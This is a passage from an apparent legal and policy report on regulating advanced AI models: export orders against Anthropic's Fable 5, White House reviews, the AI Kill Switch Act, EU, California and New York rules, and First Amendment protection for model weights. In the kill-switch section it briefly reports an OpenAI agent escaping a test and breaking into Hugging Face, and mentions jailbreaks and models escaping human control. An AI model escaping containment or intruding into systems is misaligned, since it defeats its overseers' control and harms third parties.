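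The most disputed step was to treat the use of a model as an export. When an engineer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check some code, the model runs on a server and returns an answer, but the weights never leave the server. Mayer Brown points out that the department had consistently treated such remote use as outside export law, provided that no technology or source code changed hands. It issued advisory opinions on the subject in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and they were still on its website when the letter went out. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote use, a change that would hardly be needed if the department already had that power.

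An order covering only the weights would have been easier to defend legally, since the weights are the technology itself, but Rozenshtein explains that it would have failed to achieve its aim. Ordinary users never receive the weights, so the engineer in Toronto could have carried on as before. But the order would have shut out Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers best placed to fix the fault, because export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country.

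The department might also have controlled particular answers. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and working exploit code could qualify. But this supports blocking dangerous answers, which Fable's classifiers were already meant to do. To justify cutting off every foreigner from every answer, the department would have had to show that the classifiers did not work well enough, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

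The military-intelligence rule was also an awkward basis for the letter, because the rule concerns particular countries and the letter applied to the engineer in Toronto as much as to an officer in Beijing. Mayer Brown accepts, however, that the department had reason to fear what foreign intelligence services might do with these models. Export law also excludes published material. That exclusion matters a great deal for open weights, but it did not help Anthropic, which had not published the weights of either model.

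The courts have had little chance to resolve any of this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government to have the order set aside, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. The department then withdrew the order, which removed much of the reason for the suit. Unless a court rules on the question anyway, the department can send another such letter, and the next company to receive one will face the same doubts when deciding whether to obey.

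### Requests, reviews and the White House Accord

Ten days before the June letter, the president signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It set up a voluntary process for developers to work with the government on releasing their strongest models, and a clearinghouse for agencies to share information about software flaws. Anthropic had been helping officials develop this approach for weeks when the Commerce Department moved against the company.

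OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 shows how a government can influence a release with a request that has no legal force. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI said that it had shown the new models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step before general release, while officials worked out a repeatable process. The company could have refused, but the government had just forced OpenAI's main rival to withdraw a model that was already on sale, and a delay of a few weeks must have seemed minor by comparison.

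In August the White House settled on a more regular review, in which the government tests the hacking abilities of leading models before their public release. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that officials discussed the framework privately with AI companies and did not plan to publish it. People who had seen it said it covers only closed, "state-of-the-art" models that pose a risk to national security, but outsiders do not know how the government defines "state-of-the-art". MacCarthy calls the review voluntary in name only, because companies know they could face an export order if they refuse to take part.

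The White House has not explained why it left out open-weight models. Tech Brew suggests that it did so because users could strip out the safeguards after the review, and because the administration wants American companies to publish more models that can compete with Chinese ones. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has said that the government wants the whole world to prefer American open models. MacCarthy also credits a lobbying campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against proposals to restrict Chinese models. MacCarthy thinks they won more than they needed to, since they could have opposed a ban without opposing a safety review.

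The review excludes open models, which need it more than closed models do. Anthropic could correct Fable for every user after its release, but the review is the last chance to stop a fault in an open model from spreading.

The latest agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The first firm dates came two months later. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

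The accord could reach further than the August review, because an auditor who looks at a whole company might examine how it decides to publish weights. Meta is one of the six companies, but none of the Chinese developers that publish most of the leading open weights is included. The companies will have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so the early audits may follow whatever terms each company and its auditor agree on. The commitments are also voluntary, so a company that misses a date would not break the law.

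### What made the pressure work and what limited it

The June order took effect within hours because a single company ran the models and could turn them off. Commerce officials did not have to find or persuade the users. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sold access to Fable 5 through their cloud services, but that access ended too, and customers had no copies of their own to run.

Government business gave officials less leverage, because a company can replace one customer more easily than all of them. Anthropic conceded nothing important to it when it faced the loss of its Pentagon contracts, but it made a series of commitments when the government took its best product off the market. The comparison is not exact, because in February the Pentagon wanted the company to give up a principle, while in June the government wanted better safeguards, which Anthropic also wanted.

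Using this power burdened American businesses that had done nothing wrong. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the work the order created for them. Many had built Fable into their own software, sometimes with settings that automatically selected Anthropic's newest model, so they first had to find out where they were using it. They also had to work out which of their employees and contractors were foreign nationals, in case access came back for Americans only. Moving the work to another model could require new checks on data handling and on promises to customers. If a government did this often, businesses would have a strong reason to prefer models that nobody can switch off.

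The government also faced suspicion that it was retaliating against Anthropic. Rozenshtein notes that it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, which made the order look like a continuation of the earlier quarrel. But some evidence suggests that officials did not only want to punish Anthropic. Amazon, one of the company's largest investors, raised the alarm, and the department lifted the controls in less than three weeks, once Anthropic had dealt with the fault, when it could have kept them in place.

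But a company can't easily tell a safety order from a punishment when officials write down no standard and publish no evidence. This may discourage cooperation. Amazon's researchers reported a weakness, and as a result a company Amazon had invested in lost its main product for 18 days. The next team to find a jailbreak might hesitate to report it. Rozenshtein concludes that if the government wants to switch models on and off, Congress should create a process with real standards. Anthropic similarly accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set by law and based on technical facts.

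### The AI Kill Switch Act and published copies

A bill in Congress would supply part of that legal basis. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, soon after OpenAI admitted that one of its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. According to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model or tool it has lost control of. Developers would also have to report such incidents and preserve the records so investigators could learn from them.

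The bill would fill a gap. The model that broke into Hugging Face was still in testing, so a review timed for public release would have come too late. An export order would also have been a poor fit, because the danger came from the model's own behaviour, not from its users' nationality. But the bill would not have settled the argument over Fable 5, where Anthropic had not lost control of anything and the worry was how people might use the model. DW points out that the government would still depend on the company's cooperation, since only the company's engineers know how to stop its systems.

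A shutdown order would have much less effect on a model whose weights are published. If a dangerous fault were found in Kimi K3, Homeland Security could order American hosts to stop running the model and American hubs to remove the file. An order to Moonshot, a Chinese company, would have no force in China, and even if Moonshot cooperated, it could turn off only its own service. A company in Seoul running K3 on its own machines could continue to do so.

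MacCarthy thinks people make too much of this difficulty. Most users get open models from a hub such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all four companies are subject to American law. Governments ban guns and child abuse images even though some people will always break the law, and a ban would push dangerous models into parts of the internet that few businesses use. MacCarthy sees servers and companies abroad as the real gap, and wants the United States to close it by cooperating with China. This is a fair answer for very large models, which few people can run without a commercial host, but it would make a model scarcer over weeks or months. In the kind of emergency Lieu and Moran have in mind, where a model is already breaking into other computers, the authorities would need to stop it within minutes.

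Developers can't shut down some copies of closed models either. Anthropic can't shut down the Claude models it has delivered to the Pentagon, so if one of them went wrong, an order to Anthropic would achieve nothing and the Pentagon would have to turn it off itself. Officials would at least know who was running the model. Any law that relies on a shutdown order should therefore cover whoever is running the model as well as the company that made it.

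## What export and AI laws say about publishing weights

An American developer can post a model's weights on the internet without an export licence, because US export law does not cover material that anyone can obtain. The European Union's AI Act exempts publishers of smaller open models from some paperwork, but treats publishers of the largest ones much like other developers. California's law puts nearly the same duties on large developers whether or not they publish their weights, and New York's will do the same from January 2027.

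### How publication takes weights outside US export law

Cremean (2026) describes export controls as federal rules on moving goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the most relevant ones here, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A company that wants to send an item abroad must first determine whether it is "subject to the EAR". If it isn't, the company needs no licence under these rules, however powerful the item is. If it is, whether the company needs a licence depends on how the department classifies the item, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

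The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not cover published technology and software. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the eCFR, the government's online text of the regulation, defines unclassified material as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Material can be published through a public library, an open conference or a website that anyone can visit. The definition does not depend on what the material can do, so weights that a developer uploads to Hugging Face for anyone to download and share are outside the EAR, whether the model summarises emails or writes exploits.

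The exclusion suits scientific papers well. Under an older set of official questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations, *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, a researcher can send a paper on a controlled subject to a foreign journal without a licence, because publication would make the results public anyway. Controlling one copy would therefore achieve little, and scientists could hardly work if they had to ask permission for each article.

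The department has made two exceptions. It still controls some published encryption software, unless the software meets conditions set out elsewhere in the regulations. It also controls files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool could use directly to make a gun or its frame. The gun files are the closer precedent for weights because they also do something when a machine runs them. The department could write a similar exception for some published weights, but it would then have to defend the exception in court as a restriction on speech.

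Because of the condition about further dissemination, whether weights count as published depends partly on the developer's licence. The MIT licence lets anyone pass the weights on, so a model released under it is clearly published. The first LLaMA weights, which Meta offered in 2023 only to researchers who applied, probably were not published. Anyone can download Moonshot's Kimi K3, but its licence requires some companies to sign a contract before they can sell access to it. The definition doesn't settle whether K3 is published, but it probably is, because the contract requirement limits business use more than copying.

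The same condition can put more of a burden on developers who release weights cautiously. Özcan and colleagues suggested letting only verified researchers download certain risky models. Weights released that way would not be available to the public, so they would generally remain subject to the EAR, and the developer would have to check the export rules before giving access to a researcher in another country. The developer would not have to do this if it posted the same weights for everyone.

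### The AI Diffusion Rule's control on closed weights

The Biden administration tried to control weights directly in its last full week in office. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added model weights to the list of controlled exports as ECCN 4E091. BIS feared that advanced models would help people without specialist training develop weapons of mass destruction. It also expected the models to support cyberattacks, military intelligence and mass surveillance.

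The entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the count included later training such as fine-tuning, and BIS believed no existing model met the conditions for control. A developer would have needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country, with a presumption of refusal for all but a short list of destinations. The rule also covered weights trained abroad on chips and servers under US jurisdiction, so in principle it could have applied to a Chinese laboratory's closed model.

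Open models and many of their relatives were exempt:

- Published weights were exempt, however much computing had gone into them.
- Closed weights made by training a published model further were exempt if the extra training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher.
- Closed weights were exempt if the most powerful published model had taken more operations to train. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that this held even above 10^26.

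Suppose the largest published model had taken 3 × 10^26 operations to train. A company that trained it for another 2 × 10^25 operations and kept the result secret would have been exempt, because the added training was less than 10% of the original (3 × 10^25). If the company had added 5 × 10^25, it would have needed a licence to export the weights, as would a rival that had trained a closed model from scratch on 5 × 10^26. If somebody then published a model trained on 6 × 10^26, neither company would still have needed a licence.

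BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal or smuggle closed weights when better ones were free. It also judged that, for now, the benefits of letting developers publish without a licence outweighed the risks. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* adds a political explanation. Supporters of open source had fought hard against SB 1047, a California safety bill that covered open models, before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

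Developers never had to comply with the rule. Their deadline was 15 May 2025, and that month the Trump administration told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The text remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when a new rule removed most of it, including ECCN 4E091, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the new rule also removed the provision on weights trained abroad.

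Closed weights therefore no longer have their own entry on the control list. A developer can generally send them to most countries without a licence, though not to embargoed countries or blacklisted recipients. The department can still send a single company a letter requiring it to get a licence, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

### Where export controls can still act

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only at the right chokepoints. As the regulations are written, the last chokepoint for the weights themselves is just before publication.

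Until a developer posts a model's weights, they are unpublished technology and still subject to the EAR. If the developer wants to send an early copy to a hosting company in Singapore, the department could issue a letter requiring a licence for that transfer.

It is much less clear that a letter could stop the posting on Monday. Putting a file on a public website makes it available to foreigners, which looks like an export. But under the old questions and answers, the regulations did not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". If the department still reads the exclusion that way, a licence requirement could apply to other transfers but not to the upload itself. To be sure it could stop the upload, the department would first have to amend the definition, as it did for gun files.

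A Just Security article argues against using export controls on open models. To keep a model from particular countries, a developer would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded it, which would end open access. People could still get the weights through theft or an intermediary, as buyers have done with controlled chips. The controls also wouldn't address misuse inside the United States. Like Özcan and colleagues, the article recommends matching the form of release to each model's risks. That seems right for a model close to what others have already published, but it leaves open who should have the legal power to stop the release of an unusually dangerous one. Export law at least gives an existing agency some power over unpublished weights.

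The other chokepoint is the computing a developer needs to produce weights. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) predicted that the concerns behind the Diffusion Rule would continue to motivate Trump officials. That was correct for chips. The November 2026 rule requires suppliers to get a licence before providing advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will rent more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round existing limits on chip sales.

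The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip from 2022, scores about 16,000, so the limit equals roughly 750 H100s. At typical efficiency, 750 H100s would take more than a year to perform 10^25 operations. A Chinese developer that could rent no more than this would struggle to train a very large model, open or closed.

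A developer could get around the rule by renting from several unconnected data centres, although the limit does apply to sites that operate as a single network. It could also use chips inside China or distil another company's model. Chip restrictions slow the training of harmless models as much as dangerous ones, but they apply whether or not a developer publishes its weights. China may also restrict what its companies release, since its commerce ministry proposed export controls on some AI technology in October, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

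### The EU's open-source exemption and where it ends

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. This is usually the company that developed the model and put it on the EU market, and offering the weights for download is one way to do that. Under Article 53, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to regulators on request;
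- give companies that build the model into their products the information they need;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. To qualify for either exemption, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the model. The Act's preamble says that such models can support research and economic growth, and that publishing this information already makes them fairly transparent. But published weights do not reveal what a developer trained the model on or whether it respected copyright, so the last two duties still apply.

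The European Commission interpreted the exemption narrowly in guidelines issued in July 2025. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or requires large users to get separate permission. Moonshot's K3 licence would probably fail that test. K3 could therefore count as "published" under American export law but not as open-source under the AI Act.

The exemption does not cover a model with "systemic risk", which the Act associates with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The provider of a model with systemic risk has all the ordinary duties and four more under Article 55. It must evaluate the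 model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from intruders.

A common estimate of the training computation for a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well over the EU threshold of 10^25. DeepSeek made R1 from V3, which uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the threshold. So the EU's presumption of systemic risk would probably not have applied to R1, and its MIT licence would have qualified it for the open-source exemption unless the Commission had designated it as a systemic-risk model. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token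 and would cross the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Act gave the Commission power to enforce the duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk systems such as software that ranks job applicants, but it proposed no change to the dates for these model duties. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed and Meta refused to sign.

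The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a recall would not reach copies already downloaded. According to the AI Act's preamble, early notice is especially valuable for a model due for open release, because it may be harder to ensure the provider's compliance after release.

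### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Llama 3.1 405B would fall outside it, though it is well over the European threshold. The heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in one incident. When it deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Smaller frontier developers publish a shorter report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. All frontier developers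 must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. A large developer that breaks these rules, or its own framework, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, which describes an open release. A developer's framework must explain how it protects "unreleased" weights from theft, but this requirement stops applying to weights once they are published. Publication also makes incident reporting less useful, because the developer can't monitor downloaded copies.

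New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to remove that prohibition and bring the bill closer to California's SB 53. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the Act has no exemption for developers that publish their weights.

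The federal government could still override both laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked officials to draft legislation that would override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so overriding either law would take an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit.

| Regime | What triggers it | Main duty | Treatment of open weights | Maximum penalty |
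|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export regulations | Sending unpublished technology abroad, or sharing it with a foreigner in the United States | Get a licence if the item, destination, recipient, use or an official letter requires one | Outside the regulations once published | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for a criminal violation |
| AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced; weights control rescinded in November 2026) | Exporting closed weights trained with at least 10^26 operations | Get a licence for any destination | Exempt | As above |
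| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Offering the model in the EU | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content | Documentation duties waived if the licence qualifies | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | The duties above, plus testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No exemption | As above |
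| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, risk summaries and incident reports | Covered like closed weights | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | Safety framework and incident reports | Covered like closed weights | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Whether the exemptions reward irreversible releases

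An exemption for open weights seems to get the risks backwards, because a company avoids a legal duty by publishing the weights, which it can't undo. This objection applies best to the AI Diffusion Rule, under which a developer with a model above the threshold would have needed a licence to send the weights to one trusted customer in India, but not to publish them to the whole world.

However, the rule would seldom have led a company to publish for that reason. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and sells access to it would lose far more by giving the weights away than by applying for a licence. The incentive would have been stronger for a developer that was already inclined to publish, or that was choosing between full publication and a release to selected researchers abroad. The limited release is usually safer, but it needed a licence.

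BIS's reasons for the exemption were sound for ordinary open models. Requiring licences would have threatened the research and privacy benefits that NTIA had described, even for models no better than those people could already download. But the exemption also covered any open model that was the first to have a dangerous new ability, and BIS's reasoning fails there because people could not already download an equivalent.

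The complaint is mostly wrong about the EU, where the exemption saves publishers some paperwork on smaller models and no longer applies at the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 training operations. The weakness of the EU rule is that threshold. Lawmakers use computing because it is easy to measure before a model is finished, but developers keep getting more ability out of each operation. A distilled model can gain skills from a much larger one while staying far below the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model as a systemic risk, but for open weights this would be of little use unless it acted before the release, when it may know little about the model.

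California and New York give no such reward, but their laws do little to stop a dangerous release. A developer could find that its model gives substantial help with a biological weapon, describe the finding in its report and publish the weights anyway. In California it would risk a penalty if publishing broke its own safety framework, but the developer decides how strict that framework is. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small for a company with revenue above $500 million.

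## Whether the First Amendment protects the publication of weights

No US law in force requires developers to get permission before publishing weights. If Congress or the Commerce Department imposed such a requirement, developers could challenge it under the First Amendment as a prior restraint on speech, meaning a restriction that blocks publication in advance instead of penalising it afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. But the challenge could succeed only if publishing weights counts as speech, and as of early December 2026 no American court appears to have ruled on that.

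US export law exempts published weights, so nobody has had much reason to sue over them. The First Amendment disputes over AI so far concern other matters. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes an early test in California, which is about requiring AI companies to disclose information. Judge Lin's August ruling for Anthropic protected the company's public criticism of the government, not its model.

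A lot depends on how a court classifies the rule:

| What the court decides | What the government must show |
|---|---|
| Publishing weights is not speech | A rational reason for the rule |
| The rule restricts speech, but only because of what the weights do | An important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and a restriction no greater than that interest requires ("intermediate scrutiny") |
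| The rule restricts speech because of its content | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule ("strict scrutiny") |
| The rule requires a licence to speak | Limits on officials' discretion, quick decisions and access to a court |
| The government is banning one publication on national security grounds | Proof that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage |

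### What courts have decided about code

The best-known case began when Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department said Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for both the program and the academic paper describing it, though it later dropped its claim over the paper. In 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, which treated posting encryption software on the internet as an export.

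In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. Writing for the majority, Fletcher (1999) relied on the difference between source code, which programmers write and read, and object code, the ones and zeros a computer runs. Cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is unlike a recipe because it can control a machine directly, but Fletcher replied that expression does not lose its protection because it has a function. The licensing system failed for three reasons. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, they could delay indefinitely by referring an application to the president, and an applicant who lost could not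 go to court.

Fletcher called the holding narrow. The majority thought much software is not expressive, gave no opinion on object code, and did not choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny. Snuffle's source code also filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything until someone added a missing part, so it is a poor analogy for a terabyte of model weights that are ready to run.

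The decision is no longer binding either. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). According to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024), the government settled before the rehearing and let Bernstein post the code.

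Two other appeals courts soon took up the question. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, as musicians use a score. It told the lower court to consider the code's function when applying intermediate scrutiny, and did not decide whether the encryption rules were valid. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit considered a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. It treated both source and object code as speech when one programmer communicates with another, but upheld the ban on distributing the program because the ban targeted what the program did. In an earlier case about trading software, the same court had held that instructions from a person to a computer are never protected speech.

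The newest appellate decision concerns files for printing guns. In 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed, a Texas company, unless it stopped publishing such files for people in the state. The legislature then made it a crime to distribute them to anyone there without a manufacturer's licence. In February 2026 the Third Circuit ruled against the company. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote that the First Amendment can cover code but does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. A court must consider:

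- what kind of code it is;
- how people use it in practice;
- who is communicating with whom, or with what machine;
- what the code is for;
- what it communicates, if anything.

The court dismissed the case without deciding whether gun files are speech, because Defense Distributed had not explained what its files expressed or how people used them. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) still described the ruling as improving technology companies' chances, since the court accepted that some code is speech.

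In August, the company asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Its lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), argue in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the Third and Sixth Circuits disagree about when to consider code's function. The Sixth Circuit first accepts that code is speech and then asks whether its function justifies the restriction. In the Third Circuit, a publisher must show that the code expresses something before the First Amendment applies. A developer in Ohio (Sixth Circuit) would therefore start in a better position than one in New Jersey (Third Circuit), but would still have to persuade a judge that a rule about source code extends to weights.

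### The dispute over weights

Rozenshtein thinks weights are clearly unprotected. People use source code to explain ideas to each other, but they use weights to run a model. Even an expert who reads the long list of numbers in the file learns almost nothing without running the model or analysing it with other software. Weights also don't become speech because they convey information about themselves. Rozenshtein borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, in which handing someone a padlock is the best way to teach them how it works but doesn't turn the padlock into speech.

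*AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, 2024) adds that no human writes the weights, because a training program sets them. It argues that California's SB 1047, then before the legislature, restricted the release of weights because of the dangerous things a model could do, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code, which is far more expressive. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) likewise concludes that spreading weights is conduct.

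The fullest case for protection comes from Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. Paradis argues that weights differ from code. The program that runs a model gives the computer instructions, while the weights are data, which in a language model represent a huge collection of human speech. People choose what goes into that collection, and a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that compiling other people's speech can itself be expression, even when a company uses algorithms to do it.

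Paradis also doubts that it matters whether people can read the weights. People need software to decode digital photographs and music files, and the First Amendment protects both. But a music file decodes into one recorded song, while a model's output depends on what its user asks for, and this weakens the comparison. Salib and colleagues think this flexibility shows that a model's answers are not its developer's speech. Paradis accepts that a model conveys no single idea, but replies that much instrumental music doesn't either, and the Constitution protects it.

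Other supporters of protection start with how people use models. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the First Amendment covers AI outputs because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and because developers make editorial choices when they train a model. The Abundance Institute told NTIA in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the amendment limits the government's power to restrict publishing or using open models. But a right to receive a model's outputs does not automatically include a right to its weights. Rozenshtein accepts that a ban on weights could violate users' rights if it kept them from using models, but points out that most people use hosted ones. That answer is less satisfactory for someone who needs a model that no company can monitor or change.

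Supporters can also argue that a release gate would regulate publication itself, because a company could train a model and sell access to it without permission but would need permission to publish the weights. In Bernstein's case, Fletcher rejected the government's claim that its rules were a general control on a technology, because they applied directly to material that scientists publish. The argument is strong for a small model that a university posts with a paper so that others can study it, but weaker for a commercial model whose users mostly want to run it.

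Present case law favours Rozenshtein's side on an ordinary release of a large model, because nearly everything about the release concerns a machine performing a function under the Third Circuit's test. But the answer could change with the reason for the restriction. Salib and colleagues agree that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government, and courts should presumably also strike down a rule that let developers publish only models with approved opinions.

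First Amendment protection for weights could matter for a ban on Chinese models. A company operating in Beijing has no First Amendment rights, but Americans who want its model do. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. A ban based on security flaws would be much easier to defend than one based on a model's loyalty to the Communist Party.

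### How a licensing system could survive

Even if weights are speech, the government could still require a licence in some circumstances. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, set three conditions: the censor must decide within a short, fixed time, a court must be able to review the decision quickly, and the censor must go to court and prove that the material can be suppressed. In 2002 the Supreme Court relaxed these conditions for permits that do not depend on what a speaker says, such as those for large events in Chicago's parks. Officials still need clear standards, and courts must still be able to review refusals.

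A test of whether a model can break into computers looks more like a safety inspection than censorship, so a court might apply a more relaxed standard. A test of whether it will write instructions for making a pathogen is harder to classify, because the tester is judging text. If a judge applied strict scrutiny, the government could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban training designated terrorist groups even in peaceful dispute resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. That precedent would help the government most with biological weapons, and less with a danger for which there is little evidence, such as a future model escaping human control.

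In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but wants any licensing regime to include First Amendment protections anyway. The *Freedman* conditions suggest that Congress would need to state in the law the standard a model must meet, set a deadline for the tests, and allow a refused developer to go straight to court, where the government would have to justify the refusal. The deadline would be the hardest part for the testers, who may need months to find out what a model can do with further training. But when the Ninth Circuit considered encryption licences, it objected that officials could escape their 90-day limit, not that the limit was too long.

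These protections would be worth having even if courts decided that weights are not speech, because they would also prevent the secrecy that the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* criticises in the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

### A licence, a removal order and a prosecution

A licence requirement is more open to legal challenge than the other main ways to restrict weights, because it blocks publication in advance and gives officials repeated chances to favour some publishers over others. A developer could sue without first applying for a licence, because courts allow such suits against licensing systems that leave officials too much discretion over speech. This is a problem for governments, because a licence requirement is also the only one of these measures that acts before the weights have spread. Clear standards and quick access to a court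 would make the requirement much easier to defend.

If an agency, without going to court first, ordered Hugging Face to remove a file that is already public, the order would look much like a prior restraint on further distribution. Hugging Face could also argue that choosing what to host is its own editorial decision. New Jersey's letter to Defense Distributed made a similar demand, but the Third Circuit never decided whether it was a prior restraint. The government would have a stronger case if it first persuaded a judge that distributing the file was illegal, as the film studios did in *Corley*.

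The government would also have to explain what removing the weights would achieve if copies remain elsewhere. In 1979 a federal judge barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A hub can remove a file on its own initiative because the First Amendment does not restrict private companies.

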